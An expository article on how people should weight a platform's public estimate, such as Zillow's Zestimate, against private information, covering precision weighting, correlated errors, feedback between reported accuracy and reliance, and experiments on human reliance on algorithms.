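# Weighting a platform's estimate against private information, and when reliance reinforces itself

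## A public estimate, a private signal and the errors in each

In statistics and economics, weighting a public estimate against private information means deciding how much to rely on each of two imperfect pieces of evidence about the same quantity. Everybody can see one, and only the person deciding has the other. Suppose a homeowner thinks her house is worth $1,015,000 and a property website estimates it at $970,000. How far she should move toward the website's figure depends on how wrong each figure is likely to be. The company behind the website publishes a measure of its accuracy, which can help her judge. But the company calculates that measure by comparing its estimates with sale prices, and buyers and sellers may have looked at the estimates before agreeing on those prices. If they did, the estimates themselves produced part of the match between estimate and price.

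### The terms, with one house

Both figures are guesses at the true value of the house (v), meaning what it would be worth without the platform's influence. A share in IBM has a clear market price because thousands of people trade identical shares every day, but a single house sells only a few times in many years. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, therefore define v as the average price if the same house were sold thousands of times, with the sellers' guesses and the buyers' offers varying from sale to sale. Nobody can do this, so nobody observes v. Suppose that the average for the homeowner's house would be $1,000,000.

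One could object that a house is worth whatever people will pay for it, so if an estimate persuades the whole market that a house is worth more, the estimate is not wrong. Malik and Manzoor reply that such a mistake cannot hold up a price indefinitely, and that the mistakes are upward for some houses and downward for others, so they do not amount to a rise or fall in the whole market. This reply is closer to an assumption than to an argument. Still, anyone who calls an estimate wrong needs some standard outside the prices it affects, and the hypothetical average supplies one.

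The homeowner's figure is her private signal (x). It reflects everything she knows apart from the website, including what the neighbors got for their house, what an agent told her and the state of the roof. The website's figure is the public estimate (z), which is the same for everyone who looks. An error is a figure minus the true value, so her error is +$15,000 and the website's is −$30,000. She knows neither error, because she could work out the true value from either one.

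At best she knows how large such errors tend to be. The usual measure is the variance, which is the average of the squared errors. It measures accuracy only if the errors have no general lean upward or downward. Suppose people judging a house like hers have a typical error of $10,000, and the company reports a typical error of $20,000 for its estimates. Statisticians call this typical error the standard deviation, and it is the square root of the variance. The variances are then 100 million and 400 million squared dollars. These figures come from a hypothetical case in Malik and Manzoor's paper, which mainly presents a mathematical model of home sellers and of a pricing algorithm that learns from their sales.

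The two variances average over different things. The variance of private signals, or private error (σ_e²), is taken across many people estimating the value of one house. Each house has only one public estimate, so the variance of the public estimate has to be taken across many houses valued by one algorithm. A homeowner who reads that a website's typical miss is $20,000 learns how accurate the algorithm is in general, but very little about whether it is wrong on her street.

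Precision is one divided by the variance, so halving a signal's typical error multiplies its precision by four. The homeowner's signal is therefore four times as precise as the website's estimate, going by the accuracy the company reports.

Reliance (α) is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a person puts on the public estimate. The private signal gets the rest, 1 − α. The homeowner ignores the website at a reliance of 0 and her own opinion at 1. If she weights the two figures by their precision, her reliance is 0.2. She then moves a fifth of the way from her own figure of $1,015,000 toward the website's $970,000 and values the house at $1,006,000. Here the move brings her closer to the true value because the two errors were in opposite directions, even though the website's was twice as large as hers.

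### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

If a hundred people each estimate the value of the homeowner's house from separate information, and each is typically off by $10,000, the average of their estimates is typically off by only $1,000. Some guess high and others guess low, so averaging cancels most of the error. When the errors are independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so with ten thousand people it would be about $100.

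If all hundred people now look up the house on the website and give its figure a reliance of 0.2, each of them moves a fifth of the way toward $970,000, and the average drops by $6,000. The drop would be the same with ten million people, because adding people doesn't reduce an error they all took from the same source.

Markets do some of this averaging, and Malik and Manzoor illustrate the consequences with a painting whose true value is $100. People's private valuations run from $80 to $120. After they talk and learn from one another, the painting sells for between $96 and $104. Then an algorithm prices the painting at $110, and everyone gives that price a weight of one half. Valuations now run from $95 to $115, and after the same conversation the painting sells for between $103 and $107. The range of sale prices is narrower, but most of them are further from $100. Conversation can remove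 disagreements but not an error everyone shares, because nobody has a reason to bring it up.

The average of many people's guesses can be surprisingly accurate, and a popular explanation for this "wisdom of crowds" is that independent errors cancel out. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) accepts the arithmetic but disputes that it explains every such case. The paper also notes that the error of the average can never exceed the average error of the individuals, even when their errors are not independent. This guarantee helps little when everyone makes the same mistake. If a hundred people all copy a figure that is $30,000 too low, their average is also $30,000 too low.

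A shared error can look like good evidence to an outside observer. When the hundred people in the housing example give the website a fifth of the weight, the typical distance between a person's valuation and the group's center falls from $10,000 to $8,000. Someone who saw only the valuations might conclude that people had learned more about the house. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) raises this concern about AI credibility indicators, the automated labels that indicate whether a news story is likely to be true. Many readers see the same label, and its influence can look like independent agreement among them. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that a decision-maker who has only people's final predictions cannot separate the information they share from the information each holds privately, so any weight on a prediction applies to both.

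Shared and independent errors are harder to separate in practice than in these examples. An agent who advises a dozen sellers on one street passes the same misjudgment to all twelve, and Malik and Manzoor acknowledge that any widely followed expert would have the effect they describe for an algorithm. Treating private errors as independent is therefore a simplification, though a more reasonable one for a dozen clients of one agent in a large city than for the millions of people who consult the same website.

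### The Zestimate

Zillow, an American property company, publishes an estimate of this kind, called the Zestimate. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, it estimates a home's market value, is available for more than 110 million homes, and changes several times a week for most of them. A neural network, a type of program that learns patterns from past data, produces it from tax records, earlier sales, listings, the home's size and location, and details that owners submit. The company cautions that the figure is not an appraisal. Zillow also shows a range of prices that the home could reasonably sell for. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, liken this range to a confidence interval, a statistical range that expresses how uncertain an estimate is. One listing that Malik and Manzoor reproduce has an estimate of $384,000 with a range of 7 percent on either side.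 Zillow withholds the estimate when the range becomes too wide, according to its *Building the Neural Zestimate*.

### True error and reported error

The homeowner would like to know the true error of the public estimate (σ_z²), which is its variance around the true value. No platform can tell her, because platforms observe only sale prices, not true values. A platform can instead publish the reported error (σ̂_z²), which is the variance of its estimates around sale prices.

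Zillow follows this pattern. It measures accuracy by comparing its estimates with the prices paid in sales after the period its training data cover. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to American regulators, gives the median error during 2025 as 1.8 percent for homes listed for sale and 7.2 percent for homes off the market. On a million-dollar house, those errors would be $18,000 and $72,000, and half of the errors in each group are larger. A median percentage, a variance and a range around one house are different summaries of error, though theoretical models usually represent them with a single number. All of them measure error against a price or a forecast of one, which is the feature that matters for the argument.

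Comparing predictions with later outcomes is the normal way to test them, and Malik and Manzoor say it would be correct here if the estimates had no effect on prices. A weather forecaster can score a forecast against the rain because the forecast does not affect the rain.

A sale price can differ from the true value for two reasons, which affect the reported error in opposite directions. The first is luck and bargaining, such as an impatient seller or a buyer who loved the garden. This noise makes the reported error larger than the true error, even when the estimate is perfect. The second is that the buyer and seller had seen the estimate and adjusted the price toward it. This makes the reported error smaller, because the price moves nearer to the estimate while the estimate gets no nearer to the true value.

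Zillow states that the Zestimate is "intended to track the market, not drive it", but if buyers and sellers give the figure any weight, it has some effect on the price. The asking price also affects the Zestimate, because it becomes one of the inputs once a house goes on the market. A seller who checks the website after listing is therefore partly looking at her own opinion. For listed homes, then, it is doubtful that the public estimate and the private signal err independently of each other.

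### When a loop settles

People in a crowded restaurant talk loudly enough to be heard over the noise, which comes from their own talking. The noise is at a fixed point if people respond to it by speaking just loudly enough to keep it at the same level. The fixed point is stable if the noise returns to that level after a burst of laughter, and unstable if the burst makes everyone speak up and the noise keeps rising.

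Reliance on a public estimate can form the same kind of loop. A platform reports the error in its estimates, people use that error to decide how much to rely on them, and their reliance affects sale prices. The platform then compares its estimates with those prices and reports a new error. A fixed point of this loop is a level of reliance that leads the platform to report the very error that justifies that level. The fixed point is stable if reliance returns to it after a small disturbance.

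In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, the credibility labels on news stories lack this loop because the algorithm issues one prediction per story and readers' reactions do not alter it. A home-value algorithm does learn from the market it informs, and economists have raised two distinct worries about the result. Fu and colleagues ask whether a mistake about particular houses, or one seller's eccentric price, could persist and spread to other houses through later estimates. Malik and Manzoor are more concerned with trust in the algorithm as a whole. They ask whether the reported error and people's reliance can reinforce each other even while the mistakes on individual houses fade.

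The second worry can arise without anyone being foolish. The homeowner is right to give more weight to the more precise signal, and the company tests its estimates against the best data it has. But she takes the reported error at face value, and the company does not correct it for the effect of its own estimates on prices. Under those conditions, when does reliance on the estimate settle at a moderate level, and when does it reinforce itself until people have stopped using their own information?

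## How to weight two signals by their precision

The homeowner's reliance of 0.2 is the best weight if the website's typical error is twice her own and the two errors are unrelated. A short calculation gives this weight and how much accuracy is lost by choosing any other.

With errors measured in units of $10,000, the variance of the private error (σ_e²) is 1 and the true variance of the public estimate's error (σ_z²) is 4. For now, we assume the homeowner knows both, although the error a company reports can be smaller than the true one.

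### The weight with the smallest squared error

Her combined figure is αz + (1 − α)x. Because the two weights add up to one, the error of the combined figure is the same weighted average of the two errors. If neither signal leans upward or downward, the combination doesn't either. Squaring the combined error and averaging over many cases gives

α²σ_z² + (1 − α)²σ_e²

The product of the two errors drops out because independent errors average to zero when multiplied together. To find the lowest point of this expression, take its slope with respect to α, which is 2ασ_z² − 2(1 − α)σ_e², and set it to zero. The solution is

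α = σ_e² / (σ_e² + σ_z²)

Her own squared error is the numerator of the weight on the website's estimate, so the worse her own information, the more she should rely on the website. With squared errors of 1 for her and 4 for the website, the weight is 1/5, or 0.2. The combined squared error is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8, so her typical error falls from $10,000 to about $8,900. Precision is one divided by the squared error, so hers is 1, the website's is 0.25, and the combination's is 1.25, the sum of the two.

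Under these assumptions, even a very poor estimate deserves some weight. Giving the website's estimate a small weight α reduces her own error in proportion to α, but adds the website's error only in proportion to α², which is far smaller when α is close to zero.

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published this approach in 1969 in *The Combination of Forecasts*, reprinted in Granger (2001). They had two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They objected to the usual practice of keeping the better set and discarding the other, arguing that the discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information. In a later essay, Granger (2001) recalls that the idea came from the observation that a simple average of two forecasts had beaten both of them, which raised the question of whether a weighted average would do even better.

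The derivation does not assume a particular error distribution. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) restates the Bates and Granger weights and notes that they require only that the errors have a mean and a variance.

### The same weight from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising beliefs in the light of new evidence. It leads to the same weight if both errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Before she looks at the website, the homeowner's beliefs about the true value form a bell curve around her own figure x, with variance σ_e². If the true value were v, the website's figure would come from a bell curve around v, with variance σ_z². Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so the probability she now gives to any value v is proportional to

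exp[−(v − x)² / 2σ_e²] × exp[−(z − v)² / 2σ_z²]

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Each exponent is a quadratic in v and so is their sum, which makes the result another bell curve. Its peak is the value of v that minimizes (v − x)²/σ_e² + (v − z)²/σ_z², and that value is

(x/σ_e² + z/σ_z²) / (1/σ_e² + 1/σ_z²)

This is the average of the two signals weighted by their precisions, with the same α as before. The variance of the new curve is again 0.8. LSHTM's *Calculating the posterior for the mean of a Normal distribution*, a page of university course notes, covers the general case of a prior belief and any number of observations. In the homeowner's case, her own figure is the prior and the website's figure is the only observation.

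The stronger assumption that errors are normal gives the homeowner a full set of probabilities for her house's value. For example, she can be 95 percent confident that it is worth between about $988,500 and $1,023,500. The assumption also means that no rule has a smaller expected squared error than the precision weight. Without normal errors, the precision weight is only the best among rules that use a fixed weight.

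A better rule may then depend on the gap between the figures. The homeowner's two figures are $45,000 apart, about twice the typical gap for errors of this size. If the errors are normal, the gap doesn't affect the weight. But if the website occasionally makes a gross mistake, such as recording four bedrooms as two, a large gap is a sign that it may have made one here, and she should rely on it less.

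### The cost of a wrong weight

Let s stand for σ_z²/σ_e², which is 4 in the example, and measure the combined error in units of σ_e². It is sα² + (1 − α)². Writing α_opt for the best weight, 1/(1 + s), and completing the square turns this into

s/(1 + s) + (1 + s)(α − α_opt)²

The first term is the smallest error anyone can achieve, 0.8 here. The second is the extra error from using the wrong weight. It depends on the square of the mistake, so small mistakes add little. A reliance of 0.1 or 0.3 raises the error only to 0.85, while a reliance of 0.5 raises it to 1.25 and trusting the website completely raises it to 4.

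Ignoring the website is also a mistake, of size α_opt. Reliance of twice α_opt is an equally large mistake in the other direction, and it leaves the homeowner exactly as badly off as if she had never looked. Using the estimate is therefore better than ignoring it only while reliance is below twice the optimum, which for her is 0.4. If the website were at least as accurate as she is, this limit would be 1 or more, and no amount of reliance could leave her worse off than ignoring it.

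The same rule shows how far a company can understate its error before its estimate does harm. A homeowner who believes the error ratio is ŝ chooses a reliance of 1/(1 + ŝ), which is more than twice the optimum when ŝ is below (s − 1)/2, or 1.5 in the example. So if the website's true typical error is $20,000 and the company reports less than about $12,200, a homeowner who correctly weights the two figures by the reported accuracy ends up worse informed than one who has never heard of the website. Overstating the error makes people rely on the estimate too little, but that is still better than not relying on it at all.

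Forecasters usually have to estimate weights from a limited record of past errors. Even if an estimated weight is right on average, its uncertainty adds to the variance of the combined forecast. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) give this addition as the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. With independent errors, the variance of the difference is 1 + s in units of the private error, so the addition is the formula above averaged over many mistaken weights.

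This helps explain a long-standing puzzle in forecasting. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review five decades of research in which simple averages often beat weights that should in theory be better. In the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest, a simple average came third on yearly data. Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that an average requires no knowledge of the forecasts' precision but treats them as interchangeable. That is a reasonable approximation when they are similar. If s is 1.5, the best weight is 0.4, and an estimated weight that typically misses by more than 0.1 does worse than splitting the difference. But the homeowner shouldn't split the difference when s is 4, because a weight of 0.5 is past the limit of 0.4 and she would do better to keep her own figure.

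### When the platform already has your information

So far the two errors have been independent. That fails if the website draws on the homeowner's asking price or on details she entered, because her mistakes can then reappear in its estimate. Write ρ for the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The expected squared error gains a term, 2α(1 − α)ρσ_eσ_z, and the best weight becomes

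α = (σ_e² − ρσ_eσ_z) / (σ_e² + σ_z² − 2ρσ_eσ_z)

*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) credits this formula to Bates and Granger as well. With error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0. The weight on the website's estimate therefore falls to 0, from 0.2 when the errors were independent.

One such website takes the homeowner's own figure and adds unrelated noise with a variance of 3. Its error variance is then 1 + 3 = 4, and its error has a correlation of 0.5 with hers. Its estimate contains no information she lacks, so she has no reason to give it any weight. If she still gives it a weight of 0.2, she expects an error variance of 0.8 but gets 1.12, which is worse than the 1 she started with.

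More often a platform mixes what a person told it with information from elsewhere. Suppose the website's figure is halfway between hers and an independent appraisal with an error variance of 15. The website's error variance is again 4, but its error has a correlation of 0.25 with hers, and the best weight on its figure is 0.125. A homeowner who uses 0.2 counts her own opinion twice, once directly and once through the website. Her error variance is 0.96, so she gets only a fifth of the improvement she expected.

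Correlation can also be a reason to rely more on the platform. If the platform has combined the homeowner's information with other evidence in the best possible way, its estimate already reflects everything she knows, and the formula gives it a weight of 1. In general, correlated errors shift weight toward the more precise signal. How much she should rely on an estimate that uses her information therefore depends on how well the platform used it.

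When the correlation is above σ_e/σ_z, or 0.5 in the example, the best weight on the website is negative. Both figures are then likely to be wrong in the same direction, with the website's further from the true value, so the homeowner should move her estimate away from the website's. At a correlation of 0.8, she should move it by a third of the gap between them. Radchenko and colleagues find that small errors in estimating the correlation change negative weights a great deal. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, and limiting reliance to between 0 and 1 has the same effect.

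Many forecasters go further and ignore correlations altogether. Wang and colleagues report that Bates and Granger suggested this because correlations are hard to estimate, and that later comparisons supported it. But those comparisons involved forecasting methods whose correlations had to be estimated from short records. Someone who has just typed her opinion into a website knows the source and direction of its overlap with the platform's estimate.

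Overlap also limits the value of consulting more sources. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, modeled the combination of dependent sources with normal errors and found the result quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the value of each further source can fall rapidly. Suppose the homeowner consults several property websites, each with an error variance of 4, and any two have a correlation of 0.5 because they learn from the same sale records. However many she averages, the error variance stays above 2, which is the variance she would get from averaging two independent websites that each had an error variance of 4.

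### The best weight for a group's average

A weight that is best for each person can make the group's average less accurate. When a hundred people give the website a weight of 0.2, each can expect to be more accurate, but the typical error of their average rises from $1,000 to about $4,100 because their estimates all include part of the same website error.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, derive the weight that someone who cares only about the average would want people to put on the public signal. With n people, that weight is τ_z/(τ_z + nτ_x), where τ_x is the precision of a private signal and τ_z is the precision of the public one. For a hundred people in the housing example, it is about 0.0025, compared with the 0.2 that is best for each person individually. Morris and Shin call the example simplistic because real private signals are partly based on the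 same information.

Private information also gets less weight when public forecasts improve, because σ_z² falls and α rises. This happens even if everyone calculates correctly. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, models investors who each have a private clue and an algorithm that analyzes public records. A better algorithm leaves less for the clue to explain, so investors trade on it less and prices reveal less of their private information. In one numerical example, the precision of the private information in prices fell by about 16 percent after advanced AI entered the market and investors retrained their algorithms. But in another calculation, observers with limited computing power learned about 36 percent more from prices, because prices carried analysis of the public records that they could not do themselves.

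Shimao looked for the same substitution in language models. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same company data, including past returns, and a hypothetical private estimate of the next earnings result. Across 50 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol's forecasts moved about 6 percent less than GPT-5.2's when the private estimate changed. This fits the theory, though a small difference between two models could have other causes.

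### Wanting to match other people

People often want to be close to what others think as well as to the truth. A seller whose asking price is far from what buyers expect may get no visitors, even if the price is fair. John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick.

In Morris and Shin's main model, each person chooses a number and loses more the farther it is from the true value, with weight 1 − r, and from other people's numbers, with weight r. The best choice is (1 − r) times the person's estimate of the true value plus r times their estimate of the average choice.

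The public signal is especially useful for the second estimate. Suppose r is 0.5 and the homeowner thinks everyone else gives the website a weight of 0.2. Their private errors cancel out in the average, so the average choice leans a fifth of the way from the true value toward the website's figure. To be close to it, she should raise her own weight to 0.28. But the others reason the same way, and if they all use 0.28 she should use 0.312. The process settles at

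τ_z / (τ_z + (1 − r)τ_x)

With precisions of 0.25 and 1, the formula gives a weight of 0.25/0.75, or one third. When r is zero, it reduces to the ordinary precision weight, 0.2. The weight rises from 0.2 to 0.33 only because people anticipate one another, not because anyone has misjudged the website's accuracy. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find in a broader class of models that people respond more strongly to public information when they gain from acting alike.

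Morris and Shin judge the outcome only by how close people get to the truth, because in their model one person's gain from matching others is another's loss. By that standard, everyone relies too much on the public signal, and making that signal more precise can leave people further from the truth. The figures below use their formulas with r = 0.75 and a private error of 1.

| Error variance of the public signal | Most accurate weight | Weight people choose | Resulting error |
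|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Reducing the signal's variance from 16 to 8 raises the error from 1.28 to 1.33, because people's reliance on the signal grows faster than its quality justifies. Further reductions lower the error, but the variance has to fall to 2 before people are as well off as they were without the signal.

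### How often more precision does harm

Morris and Shin's result attracted attention as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the model but disputed that reading. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if τ_z/τ_x is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). This requires r to be above one half, which means people care more about matching others than about being right. The expression reaches its maximum of one eighth when r is 0.75, so the public signal must be less than an eighth as precise as one individual's private information. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on economic data than any private forecaster, and cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones.

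Svensson also found that a public signal is better than none exactly when its precision exceeds (2r − 1)τ_x. This is the same "twice the optimum" rule, since at that precision people choose twice the most accurate weight. Because r is below 1, a public signal at least as precise as a private one is always better than none.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*. They added that when r is close to 1, a signal may need to be very precise to be better than no signal at all, and that whether a given signal is precise enough is an empirical question. Svensson's reassurance rests on the resources of central banks and doesn't automatically extend to other publishers. In the housing example, the website's precision is a quarter of the homeowner's, which is above one eighth, so making the website more accurate would help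 whatever the value of r. But if r were 0.75, people would still be better off without the website.

The reply then turned to correlated errors. It argued that a central bank may come to "see merely its own reflection" because it looks to the market for guidance while also shaping the market's beliefs. In its example, two people's private signals share a common error, which represents a flawed conventional wisdom. One of the bank's two sources contains the same error, and the other is independent. The bank can publish either its best estimate from both sources or the independent source alone. When the common error is twice as large in the bank's source as in the private signals and r is 0.5, the best estimate has an error variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for the independent source. Yet people end up with an error of 0.39 if the bank publishes the best estimate and 0.35 if it publishes the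 independent source.

The wish to match others contributes almost nothing to this difference. Setting r to zero gives errors of 0.375 and 0.333, which leaves the gap practically unchanged. The example is about overlap. A noisier signal can be worth more to people if it contains information they don't already have.

Svensson replied in a footnote that it is more sensible to consider a bank that averages people's private signals, so that the common error is equally large in the bank's estimate and in the private signals. Publishing the best estimate then lowers people's error to 0.2. People also stop using their private signals, because each is one of the bank's sources with extra noise added.

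## How people weight an algorithm's estimate in experiments

The precision formula gives the weight people should put on a public estimate, but a loop between reported accuracy and reliance depends on the weight they actually choose. The loop requires people to rely more on an estimate when the platform reports a smaller error, and to accept the reported error without asking how the platform arrived at it. Experiments partly support both assumptions, but they also show that people give too little weight to information they did not find themselves, which works against the loop.

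### Measuring the weight

Experimenters often ask a person for an estimate, show them advice and then ask again. The weight of advice is the distance the person moves toward the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and the first estimate. A homeowner who starts at $1,015,000, sees $970,000 and changes her estimate to $1,006,000 has moved $9,000 of the $45,000, so her weight of advice is 0.2. This equals her reliance (α) if her first estimate was based only on her private information.

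That condition often fails outside a laboratory. If she had looked at the website a month earlier and already revised her estimate to $1,006,000, seeing the same figure again would not change it, so the measure would be 0 even though the website's share in her estimate is still 0.2. The measure is also erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who starts at $972,000 and rounds up to $975,000 after seeing $970,000 has a measured weight of −1.5.

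Another method is to change one piece of information, hold the rest fixed and measure how much the answer changes. Shimao used this method in the earnings test of language models. If raising the private estimate by 1.6 units raises a model's forecast by 0.96, the model's weight on that estimate is 0.96/1.6, or 0.6. This method doesn't require a first estimate, but the experimenter must control what people see.

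### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to examine chest X-rays from 324 patients and estimate the probability that each patient had a particular abnormality. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's predicted probability, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, and by that standard the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

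When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but they did not become more accurate on average.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers estimated how much weight 68 radiologists gave to their own information and to the AI's, using their judgments of the same patients with and without the AI. For a yes-or-no question, log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Under Bayes' rule, a person's new log odds equal her old log odds plus a term for the strength of the new evidence, so a radiologist who followed the rule would give both terms a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own information an estimated weight of 0.88 and the AI's 0.26.

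Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an abnormality, and the AI's evidence favors an abnormality by nine to one. She should now put the chance at 90 percent, but with the estimated weights she would put it at 64 percent.

A weight of 0.26 on this scale means that the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as much weaker than it was, giving it about 0.3 times the weight they gave their own. This is different from a reliance of 0.26, because the strength of the evidence already reflects its precision. If the homeowner discounted the website's precision in the same proportion, her reliance would fall from 0.2 to 0.07.

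The radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's information as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues compared a model that assumes radiologists do this with two models in which they allow for the overlap, and the first fitted the data best. In the other two, the estimated weight on the AI is 0.25 and 0.53, so the radiologists underweight the AI in all three models, but by different amounts.

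Underweighting alone could not have canceled the benefit of the AI, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still gains. Double counting can do harm, because she may move toward the AI's estimate when she should have stayed where she was or moved away. Where the researchers' theory predicted this harm, the AI raised the radiologists' average error by 0.042, compared with an average error of 0.22 overall.

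Before the experiment, the radiologists read a summary of the AI's performance and saw fifty sample cases. Because they all got the same information about its accuracy, the results cannot show whether a better score would have led to more reliance. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether the radiologists misapplied Bayes' rule or misjudged how good the AI was. If they misjudged it, they may have doubted the stated performance figures.

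### Information people did not find themselves

People also underweight information from other people, which suggests that distrust of machines is not the whole explanation. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, asked people to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. Each person drew some balls and could learn what a partner had drawn from the same urn. A partner's draw was as informative as a person's own, so people should have responded equally to both.

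In the first experiment, with 500 people in Chennai, India, people's guesses responded 54 percent less to their partner's draws than to their own when the pair had to discuss them. When the researchers told people what their partner had drawn, so they didn't need to discuss it, the shortfall was 87 percent. In a second experiment, with 292 people, the shortfall was 41 percent when participants sat beside their partner and watched the balls being drawn. In a third experiment, conducted online with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States, it was 17 percent.

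These figures can be converted into reliance on the partner's draws. When both sets of draws are the same size, the partner's should get half of the total weight. A shortfall of 17 percent reduces that share to 0.45, and one of 87 percent reduces it to 0.12. The range is too wide to support a single correction for underweighting, but all the estimates are below one half.

Effort seems to explain part of the bias. In the online experiment, people who had to click a button to produce their own draws underweighted their partner's by 17 to 19 percent. When the draws appeared on the screen without a click, people underweighted their partner's by 4 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. A homeowner who has spent several weekends visiting houses has worked much harder for her own figure than for the website's.

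People were mostly unaware of the bias. In the online experiment, 77 percent said they had treated both sets of draws alike, but these participants responded 15 percent less to their partner's draws than to their own. Surveys that ask people how much they rely on a source may therefore measure that reliance poorly.

Reluctance to use an algorithm may fade with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12 percent by the second year. These rates don't measure how much weight the radiologists gave the AI, because a radiologist who agreed with it might have found the same clot alone. Still, if reliance grows simply because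 people get used to a tool, rising reliance on a platform is not by itself evidence that reliance is reinforcing itself through reported accuracy.

### Responding to stated confidence

The clearest evidence that people respond to stated reliability comes from an experiment that expressed it in words instead of error figures. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from older language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For 179 of these people, the researchers varied whether an answer began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They also varied the length of the explanation.

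People trusted answers from all three models tested more when the wording was more confident. For each model, the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording affected trust as if it did not. Longer explanations also raised trust but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

People in this experiment also took the model's stated confidence at face value, even though it contained no information about accuracy. The researchers had given each question all three levels of confidence in roughly equal numbers, whether or not the answer was correct. Participants' knowledge of the subjects was limited, so they had little else to go on. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. Following the model so closely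 was reasonable for people with such imprecise private information.

The experiment mainly measured people's belief that an answer was right, not how much weight they gave it when forming their own. A phrase such as "somewhat sure" also describes a single answer, while a website's median error describes its record across many houses. The experiment supports the assumption that higher stated reliability raises trust, but it doesn't show how much more a homeowner would rely on a website that cut its reported error from $20,000 to $15,000.

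### Overlooking where a number came from

To correct a reported error for the platform's own influence, people would have to consider how that figure was produced. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested similar reasoning under favorable conditions, because participants knew exactly how their information was produced. In the main experiment, 188 people, mostly students, estimated an unknown number from the signals of four equally accurate computers.

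In one task, half of the participants saw four independent signals, 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The other half saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, because the researchers had averaged each of the last three signals with the first. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who saw 12 and 10.5 could work out that the second signal was 9. But someone who averages the second set of numbers gives the first signal a weight of 0.625 instead of 0.25 and arrives at 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

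Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, if they fully corrected for the overlap in the numbers they saw, to 1, if they ignored it. With standard payments, the median score was 0.68 for people who saw overlapping numbers and 0.05 for people who saw independent ones. Most people scored close to 0 or 1. Tripling the payment for accuracy made people spend longer on the task but did not reduce the mistake.

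The mistake disappeared when there were only two computers and two numbers to consider, but one of the numbers was already the right answer, so participants only had to copy it. That makes this version different from the homeowner's case, although she also has just two numbers, her own and the website's. When the researchers used the same two signals to produce four messages, some of the neglect returned, even though the calculation was no harder. Prompting people to think about the overlap reduced the neglect.

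Enke and Zimmermann also tested and rejected an extreme face-value rule, under which people treat every number they see as an unaltered signal. People can evidently make some allowance for how a number was produced when someone explains it to them. A homeowner has a harder task because she would need to know how much other buyers and sellers relied on the website. She may accept the reported error because she lacks the information to correct it.

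The experiment in *Individual vs. Social Learning* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2020) comes closer to a feedback loop, because two people repeatedly made decisions after seeing private signals and each other's previous choices. Participants failed to account for how their own earlier choices had affected their partner's. The same kind of oversight would lead people to accept a platform's reported error. But the median participant extracted only 1.6 percent of the available information from their partner's choices, so participants barely used those choices.

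Participants in these experiments never saw an accuracy figure that their own reliance on the algorithm had improved. Their behavior in simpler settings makes it plausible that people would accept such a figure.

### Language models as users of public estimates

A homeowner could also ask a language model to combine the figures. Shimao tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol on a problem with a known answer. Each model estimated a quantity from a private estimate with a typical error of 0.7 and public observations, each with a typical error of 1.5. The correct weight on the private estimate was 0.67 with no informative public observations, 0.52 with two and 0.24 with twelve. Both models reproduced these weights almost exactly.

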